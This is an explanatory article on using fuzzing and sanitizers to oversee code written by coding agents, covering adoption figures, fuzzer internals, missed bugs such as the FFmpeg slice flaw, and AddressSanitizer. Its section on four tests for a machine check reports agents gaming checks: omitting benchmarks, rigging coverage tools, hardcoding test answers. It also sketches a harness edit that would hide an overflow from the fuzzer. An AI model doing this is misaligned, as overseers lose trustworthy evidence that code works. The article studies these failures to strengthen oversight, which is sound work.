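# Automated Fuzzing and Dynamic Analysis as Oversight of AI-Generated Code

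## Fuzzing, dynamic analysis and the oversight of coding agents

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating large numbers of inputs, running a program on each one and reporting the inputs that make it fail. It goes back to the late 1980s, when Barton Miller and a group of students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed at least a quarter of them. Fuzzing is a kind of dynamic analysis, which checks a program by running it and observing what it does rather than by reading its code. For most of its history, people used it to find security holes in software that other people had written. Software projects have now begun to produce more code than people can review, and fuzzing could help check that code because a fuzzer doesn't need anyone to read it.

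### How much code agents write

The extra code comes from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that somebody reviews before it is merged into the project. On GitHub, the largest host of such projects, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, as Rojas reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). The September total was 110 million agent pull requests, about six times the March number. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share may be higher. Agents' pull requests are also more likely to change several files (87%, against 79% of the rest), which gives a reviewer more to keep in mind.

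The companies that build the agents report larger shares. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google (2026) put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

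These percentages depend heavily on what is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code there, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide share of merged lines was closer to 50%. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest substitute is a survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools. Its 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

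The most important number for oversight is the volume of code per person. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes line by line. At the same reading speed, the job would now take eight hours, a full working day. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. That is surely right, but reviewers still have to read every line, including the unproductive ones.

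Outside the laboratories, the increases are smaller and review is already the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted late or never. Agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks that firms closed, rose by at most 12% and perhaps not at all. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Firms do not appear to have hired more engineers in response, as the study found no significant change in engineering employment, though that estimate is noisy.

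Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Successive generations of AI tools raised the number of saved changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two combine only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so at 0.25 more AI work makes up for very little missing human work.

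Reviewers are limited by reading speed, and agent-written code is also harder to read well. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that a programmer working unaided has to understand the code before changing it, or the change will not work. Reviewers face no such test before approving an agent's change, so they can wrongly believe they have understood it. Language models also produce faulty code that looks plausible, and people tend to check less when an automated system has made the suggestion. Human reviewers missed many bugs before agents arrived, so a machine check does not have to catch every bug to be useful.

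### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers named this problem before coding agents existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used the term scalable oversight for the problem of making a system respect goals that take too much time or effort to evaluate often. They gave the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its owner would like to judge the work by a few hours of close inspection, but can't do that every time, and so relies on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from the effort of evaluation to the ability of the evaluators. They asked how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires.

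Coding agents raise both difficulties. Scalable oversight is supervision of AI work that stays reliable when the work outgrows what people can check directly. An automated check would provide it if people could learn roughly as much from the result as from a careful reading of the code, and if the human time required did not grow in proportion to the amount of code. A check can meet these conditions for one class of fault and not for others. The danger is that passing tests may be no better a sign of sound code than the absence of visible dirt was of a clean office in the earlier example.

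### The parts of a dynamic check

A dynamic check has four parts: an input generator, a harness that delivers the inputs, the running program, and an oracle that checks the program's behavior for errors. The following C function contains an error that an agent or a tired programmer could easily make.

```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t size) {
    char name[16];                   // room for 16 bytes
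    if (size < 2) return -1;
    if (msg[0] != 'N') return -1;    // wrong kind of message
    size_t len = msg[1];             // stated length of the name
    if (len > size - 2) return -1;   // longer than the message
    memcpy(name, msg + 2, len);      // copy the name
    name[len] = '\0';                // mark where it ends
    return check_name(name);
}
```

The function expects a message that starts with the letter N, then a byte giving the length of a name, then the name. It copies the name into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, with room for sixteen bytes. No line checks that the name fits in the buffer. A reader can miss this because there is a length check just before the copy, but that check only compares the length with the size of the message. A message with a forty-byte name makes the program write past the end of the buffer, over whatever lies next to it. Attackers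 have long used such errors to take over programs.

The input generator produces candidate messages. The simplest kind draws random bytes. A more effective kind, the coverage-guided fuzzer, records which parts of the code each input runs, adds inputs that reach new parts to a stored set called the corpus, and mutates those inputs to produce more. A message that begins with N gets further into `read_name` than one that does not, so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and generates many other messages from it.

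The harness, also called a fuzz target, is the small program that passes these inputs to the code under test. For `read_name` it is one line long, since the function already takes raw bytes. For a function that expects an open database and a logged-in user, somebody has to write a harness that sets both up first.

When the program runs, it correctly handles an input of N, the length 3 and the letters "Ann", but if the input is N, the length 40 and 40 more bytes, it writes 24 bytes too many during the copy.

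Whether anyone notices the error depends on the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the program behaved correctly on an input. The simplest oracle waits for a crash, but it can miss this error because the stray bytes may land in memory that belongs to the same program, which then keeps running with damaged data. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program at a specific kind of error, such as a write past the end of a buffer. With a suitable sanitizer, the program halts at the copy and the fuzzer saves the message that caused the error, so anyone can replay it and reproduce the failure. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* asks for evidence of roughly this standard (a reproducer, a failing test or an argument that an attacker can reach the flaw) before anyone starts work on a reported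 vulnerability.

### Two conditions for catching a bug

A check of this kind catches a bug only when some input triggers the bug and the oracle flags the result as wrong. Let *p* be the probability that one generated input triggers the bug, and *q* the probability that the oracle then flags the result. If the inputs are independent, *n* of them catch the bug with probability 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

If `read_name` receives random 300-byte messages, one in 256 starts with N, and 240 of the 256 possible length bytes are sixteen or more, so *p* is about 1 in 273. If a sanitizer always detects the overflow, *q* is 1, and a thousand messages find the bug about 97% of the time. A fuzzer can run that many through such a small function in well under a second. Real fuzzers build new inputs from old ones, so the formula is only a rough guide. It still shows that more computing or a cleverer search can overcome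 a small *p*, but not a *q* of zero.

*q* is often zero. Suppose the agent fixes the buffer, but `check_name` now accepts the name of a suspended user. This is a logic flaw, meaning that the code runs without error but does something its designers or users did not intend. Or suppose the function returns another customer's address. This is an information exposure, a flaw that reveals data to someone not entitled to see it. Neither flaw causes a memory error, so a sanitizer reports nothing. To detect such flaws, the tester needs an oracle that can check whether the output is correct. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree, such as the old and new versions of a function, and reports any difference. Property-based testing checks a stated rule, such as "decoding an encoded value returns the original", on many generated inputs. Someone has to supply the second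 program or the rule.

### Four tests for a machine check

Whether fuzzing and its relatives can stand in for a human reviewer comes down to four tests.

Tests and fuzzers have to run the new code to find bugs in it. Many projects use continuous fuzzing, which runs repeatedly as a project changes; Google's OSS-Fuzz is the largest public service of this kind. But an old harness may never call a function that an agent has just added. Patch coverage measures the share of newly changed lines that the tests or fuzzers execute. High patch coverage is only a minimum requirement, because the harmless "Ann" message runs every line of `read_name`, for a patch coverage of 100%, without revealing a bug.

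It has to recognise a failure when one occurs, which is the condition on *q* above.

It also has to keep working when the code's author is optimising to pass it. An agent commonly sees the result of a check and revises until the check passes, which it can sometimes achieve without repairing the code. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, reports having seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the tool that measures coverage and write the expected answers to specific test cases into the program. In the example above, an agent could add a line to the harness that skips messages longer than 17 bytes, which would stop the fuzzer from reporting the overflow without removing it from the code.

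The last test is how much human time each change takes. If a harness takes *s* minutes to write and serves *n* changes, and each change produces on average *r* reports that take a person *t* minutes each, the human time per change is *s*/*n* + *rt* minutes. Only the first term shrinks as *n* grows, so whether the method scales depends on the time spent sorting through reports. According to SRLabs, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 to reduce low-quality reports and the work of validating them. A fuzzer's reports at least come with an input to replay, which keeps *t* down.

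### Where opinion divides

Regehr, a computer scientist who builds testing tools, argues that strong executable oracles can provide most of the oversight that coding agents need. In Regehr's view, an agent will do badly at anything that nobody measures, so as much as possible should be measured automatically. One example is a C compiler that Claude wrote, which passed a large standard test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it translate correct programs into wrong ones. Regehr argues that using two existing tools that generate random test programs in the testing loop would have kept those bugs out.

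Unlike that counterfactual, Regehr's other main example actually happened. OpenAI's agent Codex was writing small routines that help a compiler work out in advance what values a program can produce, with tolerable results. When given one tool that verified that a routine was never wrong and another that scored its precision, Codex produced better routines than Regehr had seen in any real compiler. Both tools are needed because a routine that gives no information is never wrong, and a precise routine is easy to write if it is allowed to be wrong. Few programs have such a neat pair of oracles. Regehr knows of none for good architecture or needless complexity, expects fuzzers to miss problems such as the misuse of a cryptography library, and advises against using current agents' code where security is critical.

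Others hold that fuzzing needs continuing human supervision, because someone has to decide what to test, which rules the program must obey and which reports matter. SRLabs says this of automated security tools in general, and wants people to be responsible for specifying what a system must never allow. SRLabs sells code audits, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But Regehr, who leans the other way, concedes that people catch some of the gaming only by watching the agent work and inspecting the result.

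Fuzzing and AI code review can also complement each other. A model that reads code can compare it with a description of its purpose, which a sanitizer cannot do, while a fuzzer produces failures that anyone can replay. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change to its code before the change is merged. The benefit of combining the two methods depends on how much the bugs they miss overlap. If each misses 40% of bugs, together they miss 16% when their misses are independent and 40% when they miss the same ones.

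## How a fuzzer searches a program, and the inputs it does not reach

Random bytes were enough to trigger the overflow in `read_name`, but most programs are harder to search. A video player, for example, rejects nearly all random inputs at its first format check, so they never reach the rest of its code. Coverage-guided fuzzers get much further by building on earlier inputs, but they miss many bugs because of the rule they use to pick those inputs.

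### The coverage-guided loop

The standard design comes from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer whose internals its creator explained in Zalewski's *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (2014). Reduced to its essentials, it works like this:

```
corpus = a few sample inputs
seen   = {}                        // edges recorded so far

repeat:
    parent = choose(corpus)
    child  = mutate(parent)
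    bitmap = run(program, child)   // stop it if it takes too long
    if the program failed:
        report child
    else if bitmap has an edge not in seen:
        add child to corpus
        add its edges to seen
    else:
        discard child
```

The fuzzer first chooses a stored input, favoring small ones that run quickly, and mutates a copy. It may flip some bits, add a small number to a value, insert a value that often causes trouble (such as 0 or the largest possible integer), delete a stretch of bytes, or splice two inputs together. AFL generally makes these changes without analyzing what a given byte means to the program.

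The compiler inserts extra instructions that record the program's route as it runs. Each time the program takes an edge, a jump from one unbranching stretch of code to the next, these instructions add one to that edge's byte in a 64-kilobyte table called the bitmap. Two edges sometimes share a byte, so the fuzzer can miss a new edge that shares a byte with one it has already seen. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the manual for AFL's maintained successor, gives the share of colliding edges as 7% for a program with 10,000 branches and 30% for one with 50,000.

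The fuzzer keeps an input if its run took an edge that no earlier run had taken. Otherwise it discards the input, even if the program went through the old edges in a new order. AFL also roughly counts how often a run took each edge, in ranges of 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127 and 128 or more. A move into a new range counts as new behavior, so AFL distinguishes a loop that runs eight times from one that runs seven times, but not 48 times from 47.

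This rule made a large difference in a test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. The starting file covered 163 edges. Over a comparable number of rounds, blind mutation raised that to 265, while AFL's guided loop raised it to 2,597. The guided fuzzer also built a nearly complete edit file in the right format, starting from a dummy text file.

### Executing a line is not testing it

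GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives an example of what the rule misses. A web server computes a size roughly as follows:

```c
size = content_length / (4312 - padding);
```

The person sending the request controls `padding`, and a value of exactly 4,312 makes the server divide by zero and crash. A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without a failure, and a coverage report would show the line as fully covered. The program takes the same edges whether the padding is 5 or 4,311, so the fuzzer does not favor either value and makes no progress toward 4,312.

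Without guidance, the fuzzer can find the bug only by chance. If the padding is a uniformly random 32-bit number, it equals 4,312 on average once in 2³² tries, or about 4.3 billion. The 1,910 runs then had a chance of about one in 2.2 million of finding the bug. At 1,000 runs a second, the fuzzer would need 50 days on average. A thousand machines could do it in a little over an hour, so adding machines is a workable solution when the bug depends on one such number. But if the bug needs two such numbers at once, the average wait is 585 million years on one machine and still 585,000 years on a thousand.

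Real fuzzers do not draw numbers uniformly, so these odds are approximate. As with `read_name`, though, full patch coverage is little evidence that the code is safe.

### Giving the search more to go on

Fuzzer developers have responded by recording more than edges, most commonly by adding comparison tracing. Little CMS, a color-management library that browsers use, rejects any file that lacks the four letters "acsp" in its header. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Coverage for Guided Fuzzing*, point out that edge coverage is the same for every wrong guess, however close. One remedy splits the check into four one-byte comparisons, each with its own edge. The fuzzer can then find the letters one at a time, in about a thousand guesses at the right positions instead of 4.3 billion. Another remedy, called CmpLog in AFL++, records both sides of a failed comparison, looks for the wrong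 value in the input and replaces it with the expected one.

Comparison tracing helps only where the program makes a comparison, and the web server divides without ever comparing the padding with 4,312. The compiler toolkit LLVM can also record divisors, which GitHub notes would expose the bug. Comparison routines that programmers write themselves cause more trouble. Little CMS has its own routine for comparing words letter by letter while ignoring case, and a fuzzer that looks at one letter at a time soon treats that branch as solved. Wang and colleagues counted 45 comparison routines that AFL++'s developers had listed by hand, more than two-thirds of them for individual programs, but such a list does not include a helper function that a coding agent has just written.

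Checksums are especially hard for a fuzzer to get past. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of the file, so almost any mutation makes it wrong and the program rejects the input. Testers usually remove the check from the version they fuzz. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic alternative in which the fuzzer disables a suspected checksum test, searches the code behind it, and then corrects the checksum in any interesting input. The correction is needed because a crash in the altered program matters little if the original program would have rejected the file.

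Value coverage deals with the padding problem directly. A tester inserts dummy branches that repeatedly halve the range of a variable, so that different values take different edges. The ordinary loop then keeps any input whose padding falls in a new range and mutates it further. Tracking every value of a 32-bit variable could create billions of paths, so testers group values into buckets and apply the method only to a few variables that outsiders control and that feed risky operations. Picking those variables takes an experienced tester's time, which fuzzing is meant to save. The fuzzer can also reach a wide bucket without ever trying the fatal value inside it.

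Some bugs depend on the order in which code runs. Suppose a program passes a file through several plugins that share global variables. Running the plugins in a different order can leave the program in a different state, even though it covers the same edges. Context-sensitive coverage therefore records each edge together with the function calls that led to it, and n-gram coverage records each edge together with the last few blocks of code that ran. Both fill the bitmap faster, and Fioraldi and colleagues report that tracking calls causes more collisions and slows the fuzzer down. Neither helps with the padding, because every padding value takes the same path through the code.

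For languages such as JavaScript or SQL, most random mutations produce syntax errors. Grammar-based fuzzers generate inputs from the rules of the format, so more of the inputs get past the parser. Somebody has to supply those rules, and the generator can still waste time. One cause is sequences of rules that keep producing inputs which cover the same code. *Reducing Coverage Equivalent Inputs in Grammar based Fuzzing* describes a way to detect these sequences and prevent their reuse. Valid inputs are also not necessarily unusual, since a grammar can allow a number to be 4,312 without making that value more likely.

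Symbolic execution treats the input bytes as unknowns, collects the conditions that the program places on them, and uses a solver to find bytes that satisfy those conditions. This works well for "acsp", but the number of possible routes through a program can grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues estimate that each letter in Little CMS's comparison routine could multiply the routes by eight, which gives 281 trillion routes for the sixteen characters of NUMBER_OF_FIELDS, a keyword in one of the library's file formats. Solvers can merge similar routes, but merging also takes a lot of computation.

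Combining these techniques helps, but still misses some bugs. In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of AFL++ tried to rediscover a flaw in libwebp, the library that Chrome and Safari use to display WebP images. Attackers had already exploited the flaw, and OSS-Fuzz had missed it. The developer knew where the flaw was, instrumented only the functions leading to it, and ran several fuzzers in parallel with comparison tracing, comparison splitting, context-sensitive coverage and n-gram coverage. After three days, the fuzzers had found no crash.

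The bug is hard to reach because libwebp reserves room for 2,954 table entries, and an image has to define five tables that together slightly exceed this number. If the tables are too small, nothing happens, and if they are too large, libwebp rejects them. About 20 bytes need very specific values, and the fuzzer gets no sign that it is getting closer. Even with a starting image that had two-thirds of the tables in place, it needed about 40 hours. The experiment left out symbolic execution, which the developer expects would also fail. The harnesses could reach the bug, since two of the project's seven crashed as soon as they received the right file.

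### The FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that an Anthropic model found in FFmpeg's decoder for the popular H.264 video format. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

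H.264 divides a frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When the decoder smooths the border of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to. Each entry has 16 bits, and FFmpeg first sets them all to 65,535, the largest number they can hold, to mean "no slice here". But the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and had no upper limit.

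Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice's number reaches 65,535, the value that marks a table entry no slice owns. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice receives that number. According to the message accompanying the fix (FFmpeg, 2026), each row of the table has a spare entry that always holds 65,535. When the decoder compares this entry with the current slice's number, the two match, so the decoder treats a block that does not exist as a neighbor, writes outside its memory and crashes.

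The flaw triggers only if the slice counter is at 65,535 when the decoder checks a spare entry. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets almost no help in reaching that state. AFL's counts reward it for adding slices only up to 128, because every larger number falls into a range it has already recorded. Comparison tracing can show that the decoder compared a slice number of, say, 3 with 65,535, but there is no 3 in the file to overwrite, because the decoder gets that number by counting slices. The fuzzer would have to add more than 65,000 slices that the decoder accepts.

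The five million hits could also come from only about twenty seconds of high-definition video. If the line runs once per block, as the neighbor check does, decoding each frame executes it about 8,000 times.

The marker value dates from 2003, when it did no harm. A refactoring (a reorganization of existing code) turned it into a vulnerability in 2010. People now often give refactoring to coding agents, and a fuzzer that runs every changed line can still miss an assumption that the change has broken. In this case, an attacker could write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build a working attack. The fix rejects any frame whose slice number reaches 65,535.

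### Large inputs, slow bugs and accumulated state

Fuzzers depend on speed, which they gain partly by excluding some inputs. AFL limits inputs to 1 MB, and the FFmpeg frame would exceed that at more than 16 bytes per slice. Triggering a flaw in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, takes an input of more than 2 GB. The flaw is an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its field and wraps around. Such bugs often require extreme sizes or counts. Fuzzing finds many integer overflows, but Galloway (2024) discovered one in the video decoder dav1d that OSS-Fuzz had missed.

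Raising the limit would not help much, because large files take longer to process and random changes to them rarely hit anything important. Changing one random byte in a 1,000-byte file hits a given four-byte field once in 250 tries on average, compared with once in 500 million for a 2 GB file.

Fuzzers also miss bugs that take too long to trigger, because they stop slow runs. By default, AFL stops a run that takes about five times as long as usual, and GitHub puts typical limits at 1 to 10 milliseconds. One flaw in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, takes 12 hours to trigger. Poppler keeps a 32-bit count of how many parts of the program are using an object, and frees the object's memory when the count falls to zero. If a file makes Poppler raise the count 2³² times, it wraps around to zero, and Poppler frees memory that it is still using. Twelve hours is too long for a realistic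 attack, so missing this bug matters little, but the same limits exclude bugs that take a few seconds, which an attacker can easily wait for. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for very large inputs or slow bugs, and recommends static analysis (automated checks of the code without running it), symbolic methods or manual review.

Servers and databases are harder to fuzz because they keep state between requests. For example, a file server might crash when a client opens a file, closes it and then writes to it. If the fuzzer has already tried each request separately, and the server returns to the same central loop after each one, this sequence takes no new edge until the crash. The fuzzer therefore does not save the first steps to build on. Many fuzzers also restart the program after every input, which erases any state that has built up.

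Snapshot fuzzing avoids some of this. The tester brings the program to a chosen state, such as one with a logged-in user and an open file, and the fuzzer restores that state before each run. The tester still has to decide which states are worth testing, and in storage systems the dangerous ones may come only after long use. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026) describes bugs whose effects appear only when operations overlap in a particular way, after prolonged execution, or during recovery from a failure. Many of these bugs also cause no immediate crash, so a fuzzer could trigger one without reporting it.

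### Tracking data as well as control flow

Established fuzzers now reach little new code. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to compare years of improvements to AFL++, and found that progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. Two other fuzzers showed the same pattern. Payer (2026) reports a similar plateau for the Linux kernel after years of fuzzing by Google, and so looked for bugs in code that the fuzzer had already reached. Blocks in that code had run fewer than 30 times on average, so they had been tested very little even though they counted as covered.

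One cause of the plateau is the fuzzing loop itself. In *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?*, Borgolte (2026) calls coverage-guided fuzzers greedy because they keep the first input that reaches a piece of code and discard later ones that reach it with different data. A discarded input may have been a better starting point for the next discovery. In *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing*, Schiller found that periodically restarting the fuzzer, so that it rebuilds its corpus from different early choices, improved both exploration and bug discovery.

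A more ambitious remedy is WingFuzz, built by Wang and colleagues, which also keeps inputs that make the program use new parts of its constant data. This matters for programs that store their logic in tables. For example, the packet-filtering library libpcap reads filter expressions with a short loop that looks up each step in a 42-kilobyte table. A few inputs cover the whole loop, but the table describes 1,780 intermediate states, which WingFuzz can tell apart. The extra recording cut the number of runs per second by 34%, but WingFuzz still reached 14% more code than libFuzzer, the fuzzer it extends, over 23 hours on a standard set of programs.

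It also found 28 unknown bugs in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested heavily. Two of them had been in Little CMS for 14 years, and both continuous fuzzing since 2016 and a manual audit in 2018 had missed them. The other 26 seem to come from one project, the Serenity operating system, where AFL++ found four bugs in the same time and libFuzzer found none. This is a striking result for Serenity, but it is weaker evidence about well-fuzzed software in general than the total of 28 suggests.

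*StorFuzz* (Weiß, Holl and Borgolte, 2026) provides broader evidence. The fuzzer tracks the values that a program writes to memory, on the theory that a program's state must be somewhere in its data. It starts from inputs produced by months of OSS-Fuzz runs and keeps new ones that lead to different stored values. Recording every value would overwhelm the fuzzer, so it simplifies the values and concentrates on data that the program keeps for a long time. StorFuzz found 50 new bugs in seven OSS-Fuzz projects, including one that had been in the video player VLC since 2011. It outperformed two other fuzzers on 11 of 23 test programs and matched them on the rest. In at least one case, according to Borgolte, OSS-Fuzz had already run the faulty code but had never reached the state that made it fail.

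Borgolte concludes that fuzzing is limited by the choice of which inputs to keep, not by a lack of computing power. The results from StorFuzz support this for the bugs it found, though simplified values can still hide the one exact number that matters. A fuzzer that searches better still needs an oracle. Of the 26 bugs WingFuzz found in Serenity, only six were memory errors. Fourteen were detected because Serenity's programmers had written assertions, statements of what must be true at a given point, and the program stopped when one was false.

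## Sanitizers and the errors they make visible

In C and C++, the most dangerous errors that leave a program running are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes memory it should not. Sanitizers let a fuzzer detect these and several other silent errors.

### Why many memory errors cause no crash

Suppose an agent tidies `read_name` and deletes the line that rejects a stated length longer than the message. Someone then sends a 12-byte message containing N, the length 15 and ten letters. The function copies the ten letters and the five bytes that follow them in memory. All 15 bytes fit in the `name` buffer, so the copy writes nothing outside it.

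The program would almost certainly keep running. An operating system allocates memory in pages, usually 4,096 bytes each, and stops a program only when it touches a page it isn't allowed to access. Five stray bytes cross into a new page from only about one in 800 starting positions, and the next page often belongs to the program anyway.

One older remedy places each object next to a forbidden page, so that an overflow crashes the program at once. This uses a lot of memory, since even a 12-byte message takes up a whole page. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reports that a tool of this kind ran out of memory on 12 of 18 benchmark programs. Valgrind, which adds checks to a program after compilation, slows programs about twentyfold and misses most overflows of local variables such as `name`.

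### How AddressSanitizer works

AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany and colleagues built at Google, adds its checks during compilation. Before a read or write, the program looks up whether it may use that memory. It finds the answer in a separate region called shadow memory, which has one byte for every eight bytes of ordinary memory:

shadow address = ⌊address / 8⌋ + offset

The offset is a constant that depends on the platform. One shadow byte is enough because objects on the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, start at multiples of eight. In any group of eight bytes, the program may therefore use all of them, none of them, or only the first few. A shadow byte of 0 means that all eight are valid, a number from 1 to 7 means that only that many are valid, and a negative number means that none are. The check works like this:

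```
s = the shadow byte for this address
if s is not 0 and (address mod 8) + access size > s:
    stop the program and report the error
```

AddressSanitizer catches overflows by surrounding objects with red zones, stretches of unused memory that it marks as forbidden. The compiler adds them around global and local variables. For the heap, AddressSanitizer replaces the standard allocation functions with versions that leave red zones between blocks. In the original version, these heap red zones were 128 bytes wide by default.

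Programs can also use a block after freeing it, when the memory may already hold something else. AddressSanitizer marks a freed block as invalid and puts it in a quarantine, a queue that delays its reuse. The original quarantine held 256 MB.

Now suppose the 12-byte message occupies heap addresses 8,000 to 8,011. Its shadow memory looks like this:

| Addresses | Contents | Shadow byte |
|---|---|---|
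| 8,000–8,007 | First eight bytes of the message | 0 |
| 8,008–8,015 | Last four bytes, then red zone | 4 |
| 8,016–8,023 | Red zone | negative |

If the function copies one byte at a time, its last valid read is at address 8,011, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by eight. Since 3 + 1 is not greater than 4, the read goes ahead. Address 8,012 has the same shadow byte but a remainder of 4. Since 4 + 1 is greater than 4, the program stops before it reads this first invalid byte.

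The report gives the line that made the bad access and the lines that allocated and, if relevant, freed the memory. False alarms are so rare that LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* manual advises anyone who thinks they have found one to look again. Both features reduce the time a person spends on each report.

On the benchmark programs, AddressSanitizer increased running time by an average of 73% and memory use to 3.4 times the original. According to LLVM, the typical slowdown is now twofold. A fuzzer with AddressSanitizer therefore tries about half as many inputs per second, but for overflows like this one, *q* (the probability that the oracle flags the error) rises from almost zero to almost one.

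In its first ten months of use on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, AddressSanitizer found more than 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 uses of freed heap memory. It also found three memory errors in benchmark programs that people had used for years to compare the speed of computers.

### Uninitialized data, undefined behavior and data races

AddressSanitizer checks whether the memory a program accesses is valid, but not whether the program has set its contents. If a program reserves room for ten numbers, sets one and reads another, the read is within bounds, but the value is left over from whatever used that memory before. Sending that value to a user can leak secrets.

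MemorySanitizer detects these errors by tracking which values the program has set. It doesn't report an unset value when the program only copies it. It stops the program when the value affects what the program does, for example by deciding which branch to take or serving as an address. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* manual says the tool typically slows a program by a factor of three and doubles its memory use. An optional mode also records where the unset value came from, which slows the program by a further factor of 1.5 to 2. Developers also have to compile nearly all the program's libraries with MemorySanitizer. Otherwise, it doesn't track the values that a library sets, and it raises false alarms when the program uses them.

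UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer inserts tests around additions, shifts, divisions and array accesses to catch operations whose results the C and C++ standards leave undefined. One example is adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. Compilers can optimize code as if such operations never happen, and sometimes remove a programmer's safety check as a result. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* manual describes the tests' runtime overhead as small but gives no figure.

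UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's default settings can hide errors from a fuzzer. Most of its checks print a message and let the program continue, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes misses these errors unless the tester sets the checks to stop the program. The default checks also leave out unsigned overflow, in which a number wraps around to zero, because the language defines the result and programmers often rely on it. Testers can turn this check on, but then someone has to separate deliberate wraparounds from mistakes.

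ThreadSanitizer looks for data races. These occur when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. ThreadSanitizer records memory accesses along with events such as locking, which force one thread to wait for another. It reports two conflicting accesses if nothing forced one to come before the other, even if they did not happen at the same moment. This makes the program run much slower and use much more memory, according to LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* manual.

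| Sanitizer | Errors it detects | Typical slowdown | Memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Out-of-bounds accesses, use of freed memory | 2× | about 3.4× |
| MemorySanitizer | Use of uninitialized values | 3× | 2× |
| ThreadSanitizer | Data races | 5–15× | 5–10× |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Undefined operations, such as signed overflow | small | no figure |

Developers cannot combine the address, memory and thread sanitizers in one program, according to LLVM's *Clang Compiler User's Manual*. Potapenko (2016) explained in *Using Multiple Sanitizers on one program* that their slowdowns would add up and their combined memory use would slow the program further. Developers can, however, combine AddressSanitizer with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer.

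A project that wants all four therefore needs at least three builds. Running every input through all three takes roughly 10 to 20 times as much computing as running it once without sanitizers. Fuzzing with AddressSanitizer and replaying only the saved corpus in the other builds takes less computing, but this misses an uninitialized read if the fuzzer discarded the input that causes it.

### What sanitizers miss

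AddressSanitizer puts red zones between objects, so it can miss an overflow inside one. Suppose `read_name`, with its length check restored, copies the name into this structure:

```c
struct user {
    char name[16];
    int  is_admin;
};
```

The last byte of a 17-byte name goes into `is_admin`, which could make the sender an administrator. AddressSanitizer reports nothing, because the whole structure is valid memory. The function's next line writes an end marker to `name[17]`. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer would catch that write, because the compiler can compare the index with the array's declared length. Without that line, both sanitizers would miss the error.

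Programs that request one large block of memory and divide it up themselves have the same problem. Their developers can mark unused parts of the block as invalid, but LLVM warns that this can cause false alarms if they compile only part of the program with AddressSanitizer.

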